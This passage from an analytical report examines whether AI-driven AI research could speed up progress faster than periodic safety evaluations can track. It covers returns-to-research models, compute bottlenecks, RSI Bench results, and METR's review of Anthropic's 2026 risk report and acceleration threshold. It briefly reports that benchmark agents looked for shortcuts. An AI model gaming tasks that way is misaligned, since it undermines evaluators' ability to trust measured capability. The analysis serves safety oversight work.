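The methods in the November update also give dates more than a year apart. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. A company that completed a full test on the day of the update and tested every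 six months would next test in May 2027. That is three months after the earliest of these dates, two to four months before the July and September dates, and about a year before the last.

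## How fast automated research could go

Once AI systems do most AI research, the time between models depends on how much each additional round of research improves the software, and on whether anything other than research slows progress. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, have modelled how much research improves the software and examined several possible bottlenecks.

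### Returns to software research

The model describes a company that has a fixed stock of chips and uses AI systems to do all its research. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that those chips can do. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

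Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do research twice as fast. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Together these give

time for the next doubling = (2^(1/r) / 2) × time for the last one

If r exceeds 1, the factor in brackets is below 1 and progress speeds up. If r is less than 1, the factor is above 1 and progress slows down.

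Suppose the company has 100 units of past research and its AI systems add 10 units a month. With r = 2, efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141 units, after 4.1 months. The next doubling takes another 59 units, but the AI systems now add 20 a month, so it arrives 2.9 months later. With r = 0.5 the first doubling takes 300 new units, or 30 months. The second takes 1,200 units at 20 a month, or 60 months.

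| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 months | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 7.4 months | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 months | 60 | 120 | 240 |

At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 14 months. Software would reach some limit first, though nobody knows what that limit is.

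In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.25 in the simple model. Davidson thought the number could be as low as two (r = 2) or higher than ten (r barely above 1). A small difference in r can therefore determine whether an explosion is fast or very gradual.

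Davidson and Tom Houlden turned such estimates into probabilities in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They counted years at the recent pace of progress, which came from chips and software together, although in their scenario all the progress would have to come from software.

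Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. If three years of progress happened in one year, models would improve by nearly that much between two annual reviews.

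### Faster progress without an explosion

An r below 1 is less reassuring than the table suggests, because companies keep buying chips. If the number of AI researchers grows with both chips and software, steady growth satisfies

software growth = r × (chip growth + software growth)

which gives

software growth = r × chip growth / (1 − r)

Without feedback from software to research, growth would be r × chip growth. This feedback multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 5 at r = 0.8. Progress settles at a higher speed instead of accelerating indefinitely.

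Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, combines this effect with another: a company can add AI researchers much faster than it can hire people. Davidson's quick best guesses give software progress 3.3 times as fast as before. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growth in compute for the other half, the overall pace rises by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3 ≈ 2.1

That is already too fast for a six-month evaluation interval with a 6x buffer, so a schedule can fail without any intelligence explosion.

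### Experiments need chips

The simple model assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research output. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips stays the same. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research output no matter how much the other grows.

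The standard formula, with equal weight on compute C and labour L, is

research = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to √(C × L). The table shows how much research would increase if labour grew and compute did not.

| σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
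| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |

In the last row, a data centre full of superhuman researchers could do no more than double the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in their baseline version, but complements in a second version that accounted for the growing size of the best models. Researchers can make a lot of progress with a fixed stock of chips if they can learn what they need from small experiments, but if they have to test ideas near full scale, each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. The data were not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

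*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of scarce compute: running experiments, running the AI researchers and training the next model. It also considers shortages of data and human labour. Any of these shortages could weaken the link between a more capable model and better algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the human bottleneck and leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments outside its model. It models research as many tasks that complement one another. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Shrinking that share matters a great deal when tasks are complements, because if people still have to do a tenth of the work, making AI ten times faster at the rest mostly leaves more work waiting for them.

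If bottlenecks mean that doubling software efficiency multiplies the rate of research by 2^k instead of 2, progress accelerates only if r × k is greater than 1. With σ = 1 and equal weights, doubling labour raises research by a factor of √2, so k is 0.5. A loop with r = 1.5 then has r × k = 0.75 and does not accelerate. But k could be higher, because smarter AI researchers may choose better experiments and more efficient software means some experiments need less compute.

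### Training runs that take months

A better algorithm often helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. In early 2025 a leading training run took about three months, and frontier models arrived one to two years apart. If runs stayed that long while research sped up, training would eventually take up most of the time between model generations.

A company can avoid some of this delay by using part of its software gains to shorten training. If an algorithm halves the compute a model needs, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided it can spread the work across enough chips. On Forethought's median estimate, five doublings of software efficiency double the pace of research, and a sixth doubling halves the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer than it would if models did not need retraining.

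The delay is much larger if automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. Forethought simulated this case and measured the time from full automation until capabilities became infinite, which stands in for whatever limit real systems would reach. The rows differ in assumed starting speed as well as assumed returns. Software initially doubles every 1.4 months in the top row and every half month in the bottom row.

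| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Equivalent r | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concluded from these results that an explosion would probably last more than ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or companies could make large gains without retraining. The second condition is the bigger problem for a testing schedule. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a model take effect almost at once, and further post-training can improve an existing base model. A company might therefore produce a much more capable version every few weeks, even though retraining limits how often it can produce a new base model. Google's rule is weak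 in this situation because it treats versions built on the same foundational training run as one model.

### Methods that need scale, and data that runs out

Past trends may be a poor guide to a software-only explosion because some algorithmic gains depend on growing training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, measured efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

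That would roughly halve r, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes, and could very plausibly block an explosion. At Davidson's median, r would fall from 1.25 to about 0.6, and each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the one before. However, scale dependence can also favour an explosion. Larger runs may lead to methods that nobody could find with smaller ones, so if an explosion began after a few more years of compute growth, there might be more to discover than the historical record implies.

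Data limits look less likely to stop the loop. Software progress includes learning more from the same data, and researchers can reuse a dataset in every experiment. But Forethought gives two reasons why the early part of an explosion might be slower than its models predict. First, today's AI systems understand a technique such as the Transformer because they have read millions of explanations and programs that people wrote about it. When AI invents a replacement, that material won't exist, and systems that need many examples to learn may become worse at research until they can generate their own. Second, companies now improve the quality of their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, which takes time and compute.

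Forethought thinks these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Even if each step takes 50% longer, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones. This argument works if the proportion stays constant. If building better data becomes harder with each generation, r falls and the loop could stop accelerating.

### Lambert's frictions

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that a few adjustments to one parameter capture what goes wrong in practice. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models, each generation improves more than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development, and in 2026 he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions. For example,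 adding more agents and compute to a problem also adds repetition and waste. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of Lambert's argument is the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. In the r model, this means a low value of r, but Lambert gives no estimate showing that r is below 1.

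Lambert points out that AI agents can already do narrow research, running experiments to improve one number such as a model's loss on a test set, but people don't always find a model with lower loss more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging abilities that the experiment did not measure. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance. An agent that quickly makes the first 97% of the improvement might therefore save less time than its scores suggest.

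Data from before the summer of 2026 fit both this view and its opposite. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability. Three measures showed clear acceleration, and the best overall fit was two straight lines, one for older models and a line two to three times as steep for models that reason before they answer. That looks like a single change of method followed by steady progress, but several curves that keep getting steeper also fit individual measures well. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, the easily checked fields that Salvaggio singled out. The fourth measure showed no acceleration; on it, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

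### What RSI Bench can show

RSI Bench, a newer test that Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, bears directly on whether agents can do AI research unaided. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models cheaper to run.

In each task an agent receives a working solution and tries to improve it. It can run as many experiments as it likes within a fixed budget of at most 12 H100-hours, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip running for 12 hours. Scale grades the result on a hidden test. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the theoretical best, such as perfect accuracy. A solution worse than the original gets a negative score. If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves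 74%, the agent has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap.

Thirteen frontier models made three attempts at every task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts, but made real progress on infrastructure and post-training.

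The theoretical best is often impossible to reach, so even an excellent researcher might score far below 100, and the 29.7% does not mean that AI is 30% of the way to automating research. Scores from skilled people with the same budget would make the result easier to interpret. The budget also limits what the benchmark can detect. Twelve hours on an H100 allow roughly 10^19 arithmetic operations, about ten million times fewer than California's threshold for a frontier model. If the most valuable pre-training methods show benefits only at large scale, neither an agent nor a person could demonstrate one here. The low pre-training score is good evidence that agents struggle with small experiments of this kind, but weaker evidence about what they could achieve with a company's full resources.

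The result is also consistent with reports that AI is already speeding up research, since people can still choose the experiments. The benchmark is better suited to tracking change, because Scale can run identical tasks on each new model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7 about a month after GPT-6 Astra had scored 24.9. A company could use a jump on such a test as a trigger for an evaluation outside its regular schedule, particularly a jump in pre-training, where agents now have the furthest to go. It should not take a low score as a reason to wait, because the small budget makes failure hard to interpret. Lambert's objection about narrow research still applies to success on the benchmark, since each task has one number to improve.

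### How views moved in November 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, drew out what the doubled pace that METR estimated there would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in four steps:

1. Growth in compute has not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. They would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
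2. Algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour must rise by the square of that number, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to the tenfold estimate.

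A tenfold increase means every researcher does ten days of work in one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. The agreement with the staff's own reports is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculated result would be quite different if σ were not 1.

The next step is a simple extrapolation, which Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes at length. Cotra estimates that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from modestly accelerating research to doubling the overall pace. At twice the speed, the same amount of progress takes six months, after which the pace doubles again. The following doublings take three months and then six weeks. The series

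6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …

adds up to 12 months, so Cotra's naive forecast is extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra expects software to hit a ceiling before capabilities become infinite, but thinks that the ceiling is very far away.

This forecast assumes that METR's estimate is correct, that acceleration is smooth, and that each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress as the last. If each doubling required two years' worth of progress instead of one, it would take twice as long, and the series would end after two years.

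The labour requirement is a useful check on the extrapolation. On the 9x baseline, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, 7 times as fast to quadruple it, and 15 times as fast to raise it eightfold. If labour has to rise with the square of the algorithmic speedup, the three stages need 9, 49 and 225 times as much of it, even before ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of the pace therefore takes about five times as much labour as the last. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of AI workers the world's chips could run was growing about 25x a year, or fivefold every six months. The first of Cotra's future doublings would need little more than a continuation of that trend. The second needs a similar increase in three months and the third in six weeks, so they depend on AI improving its own efficiency much faster than people have, or on gains in quality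 that the count of AI workers leaves out.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the same evidence more cautiously. He distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. The evidence made him much more confident in the first claim, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident in the second, after dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

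In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability greatly increased labour. In the second stage, the extra labour has to produce more total research without faster growth in compute. A doubling of progress rules out the strongest bottleneck views. For example, in the table above, if labour and compute are complements with σ = 0.5, research can reach at most twice its old rate, below the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra considers likely. But compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, which Davidson had always found more plausible, and scale-dependent methods remain a concern.

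In the third stage, more research has to produce more capable models. Part of the recent acceleration came from easier progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, which suggests that research improves models slightly more than Davidson had thought. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise that estimate further, since easier progress would then have to explain more of the acceleration.

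Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way", which seems the better reading of the evidence. One observed doubling shows that the loop has some strength, but r × k concerns the next doublings, when the company has already put AI to its easiest uses in research and the chips are busier. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society cannot handle that.

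Others moved closer to Cotra. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027, having put it most of a decade away earlier in the year. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Davidson that gives about a year until superintelligence, but only if a software-only explosion occurs. Much of the apparent disagreement between Davidson and the more alarmed forecasters is about how likely such an explosion is.

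### Generation gaps and evaluation intervals

To compare these views, we define a generation as the amount of progress that used to take a year, the short end of the range that Forethought reported for frontier models in early 2025. On the 9x baseline, a 6x buffer lasts 9.8 months at the old pace, and proportionally less when progress speeds up. If testing and response together take two months, the longest evaluation interval that works is the buffer's duration minus two months.

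| View | Overall pace | Gap between generations | A 6x buffer lasts | Longest workable interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction cancels out the acceleration | 1x | 12 months | 9.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Davidson, without an explosion | 2–3x | 4–6 months | 3.3–4.9 months | 5 weeks to just under 3 months |
| Three years of progress in one | 3x on average | 4 months | 3.3 months | 5 weeks |
| Ten years of progress in one | 10x on average | 5 weeks | 1 month | None |
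| Cotra, next six months | 2x | 6 months | 4.9 months | Just under 3 months |
| Cotra, following three months | 4x | 3 months | 2.4 months | 2 weeks |
| Cotra, following six weeks | 8x | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | None |

A six-month evaluation interval is short enough only in the first row. Lambert's view comes closest to that row, although he too expected a burst of rapid progress first. Quarterly tests are slightly too slow even if the pace doubles, and if it triples, the company would have to test about every five weeks. The two rows for compressed progress use averages, so they understate how often tests would be needed late in an accelerating explosion, when new generations arrive much faster than at the start.

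Training time could make the shortest gaps unrealistic for new base models. If a run still takes three months, a company cannot train a new generation from scratch every six weeks unless runs overlap. Post-training and better tools could still shrink the gaps that far, and a test scheduled around new base models would miss those gains.

In the two rows where no interval works, testing and response take longer than the buffer. If AI helped cut testing and response from two months to two weeks, the company could keep up with an eightfold pace by testing every three weeks and a tenfold pace by testing every two. A company that expects progress to accelerate therefore gains more from preparing its safeguards in advance than from testing more often.

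## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's review

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and METR each estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. This is the closest a periodic report has come to a real test against accelerating research. Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirms. METR published its assessment of those models on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date.

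### Twice the earlier rate of progress

Under Anthropic's policy, its models can cross the capability threshold for automated AI research in two ways. They might become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
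2. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

The "earlier rate" refers to two rates. One is the rate Anthropic would expect today if AI contributed little to research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Progress has to be twice as fast as both.

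Anthropic reworded this threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date, to exclude the case where progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Its reason was that the same steady trend might continue. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of an intelligence explosion, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

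Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, as a footnote in the policy points out. Take the simple model from the previous section, in which labour and compute matter equally and σ is 1. Twice as much labour then raises research output by √2, so algorithms improve about 1.41 times as fast. If raw compute still grows 3x a year, effective compute grows by

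3 × 3^1.41 ≈ 14x a year

The old rate was 9x, so overall progress is only about 20% faster. Doubling the overall pace takes nine times as much labour, according to the calculation in the previous section.

Large productivity gains are therefore compatible with a modest acceleration, and are hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter meaning for such figures. By its definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay considered it very unlikely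 that Anthropic's models were that useful yet.

### What Anthropic reported in August

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"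 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's criticism is fair. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate, but a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the company had some distance left to go, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure.

The report also disclosed two unreleased models, whose results Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 was broadly similar to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Model 2, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, was somewhat more capable. Anthropic measures general ability with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2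 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give an internal model a full range of general skills. If so, the double-rate criterion could miss gains in AI research ability, because it concerns overall capabilities. A company could train a model mainly to do AI research, and scores on a general index would hardly rise until that model had helped build the next one.

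The August report made an important improvement on the February one by estimating how much AI was accelerating research. METR (2026) had reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found the evidence inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating it completely.

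### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

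METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to. It worked from the scores Anthropic supplied and the dates each model became available to most employees. Those dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
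|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2x; neither 1.3x nor 3x would be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on what METR assumes about how much harder one benchmark question is than another, which nobody knows exactly. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than they are on the index, recent gains were larger than they look. Changing this assumption produced the range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

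METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the finding of a doubling, while the second would mainly weaken the comparison with other developers. Anthropic also had a slow stretch just before October 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

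All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a computer or an expert can grade. METR's result is weaker evidence about judgement, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

Including data from unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9x. The added data also makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue this from public models alone.

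A mixture of the two explanations remains possible. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also matches the points quite well. This matters for the criterion because a jump raises the average pace for the year in which it happens but gives a company little basis for predicting the next year's pace. If dprkay is right, Anthropic's models improved about as much as METR estimated, but the lasting pace was well below double the old rate.

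More data would help to distinguish a jump from a faster trend, but slowly. If a company produces models at a steady rate and their scores are equally noisy, the uncertainty in the slope of a fitted line shrinks with the length of the record to the power of 1.5. To halve it, the record must become

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6 times as long

METR had 12 months of data after October 2025. Halving the uncertainty about the new slope would take another seven months. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in more than a year. Testing the same models more often would not solve this problem.

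### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role when it began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The estimate that AI made staff 12 times as productive came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

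The best objection to METR's explanation comes from the pseudonymous forum user nostalgebraist. After METR's report appeared, a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents, which were not yet capable enough to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

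This explains why the acceleration started when it did, and it is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why the faster pace continued for a year. A new training method usually yields its easiest gains first, so other gains have to replace them as they run out. METR's view is that AI supplied those gains. But OpenAI also sustained a faster pace at a time when AI could do much less of the research, so persistence alone is not strong evidence of automation.

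METR may have had a convincing reply, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration.

### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the terms of METR's access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

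METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The redactions included its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked closely at each one or had too little data to find any.

Anthropic had explained its reasoning three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help malicious actors and others, such as information about compute and training, were commercially sensitive. It would instead give METR "employee-like access" and let METR publish reasoned conclusions.

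Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

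If the redacted material describes how to make AI research faster, publishing it could shorten the time everyone has to prepare. But governments and other researchers would need that evidence to judge how much time remains. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A government body with access to the full version could check the work without helping competitors. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Congress should subpoena the company.

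### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

METR published its review of the August report alongside its assessment. In the review, METR rated the July models' catastrophic risk as low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

Those two findings are compatible because the double-rate criterion measures a company's rate of progress, which can be fast while its current models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The danger is in what the next few generations of models might do.

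In early November, Anthropic came closer to METR's view, telling investors in the papers for its stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra went further on 6 November. She had not seen the unredacted assessment, but based on the public version and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

The criterion's wording supports Cotra on several points. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, not prove that automation caused it. METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard. Expecting a doubling is also enough, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait until it has observed one.

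The weak point is the comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose that overall progress is exactly twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Everything else would then have raised the pace from 1 to 1.2, and AI's contribution is

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. On this reading, Anthropic had doubled its pace compared with its own past but not compared with a present without AI. It would cross only if it expected AI's contribution to keep rising. Benzinga's account suggests that Anthropic's public statement in August also used this comparison, which would explain part of the apparent disagreement with METR.

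The historical baseline is also ambiguous. The policy refers to the fastest sustained progress that "we've observed" without significant help from AI. If this means only progress in Anthropic's models, METR's estimate is close to double the baseline. If it includes OpenAI's faster progress after 2024, the baseline is higher and Anthropic probably fell short of doubling it.

Even if everyone agreed on the comparison, METR's main estimate would be too uncertain to settle whether the true figure exceeds 2. If the estimate's errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2 and over a 97% chance that it exceeds 1.5. These probabilities ignore METR's other choices of analysis, but they show why a threshold of exactly 2 led to disagreement and a threshold of 1.5 might have given a clear answer. Anthropic's policy already mentions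 that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That largely ended the dispute about November but not the one about July. In July the private estimate was already just below 2 and Anthropic could have acted on an expected doubling, so METR's word "plausible" seems right. It would be too strong to say that the July models had crossed the threshold, because some of the best evidence for a lasting acceleration came from models Anthropic built later.

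Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. Its plans at that level include pursuing ambitious security projects, keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development, which other AI systems would search for threats, and systematically testing its models' alignment. Outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also becomes compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review in August anyway, but Mowshowitz noted at the time that it hadn't.

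Mowshowitz also predicted that if a model technically crossed such a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model was plainly dangerous but hadn't technically crossed the threshold, he expected the company to act as though it had. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against the first prediction, since the company accepted that it had met a threshold while METR still considered its July models low-risk.

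### Where the 113 days went

If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in 113 days as it would previously have made in 226 days, or more than seven months. The equivalent would be just under five months at 1.3 times the earlier pace, and about eleven months at three times.

| Period | Main activity | Days | Progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 12 August | Anthropic finishes its report | 28 | 1.8 months |
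| 12 August to 29 October | METR investigates | 78 | 5.1 months |
| 29 October to 5 November | METR prepares to publish | 7 | 0.5 months |
| Total | | 113 | 7.4 months |

On the baseline used throughout this report, a doubled pace means that effective compute grows 81x a year. In 113 days it would grow

81^(113/365) ≈ 3.9x

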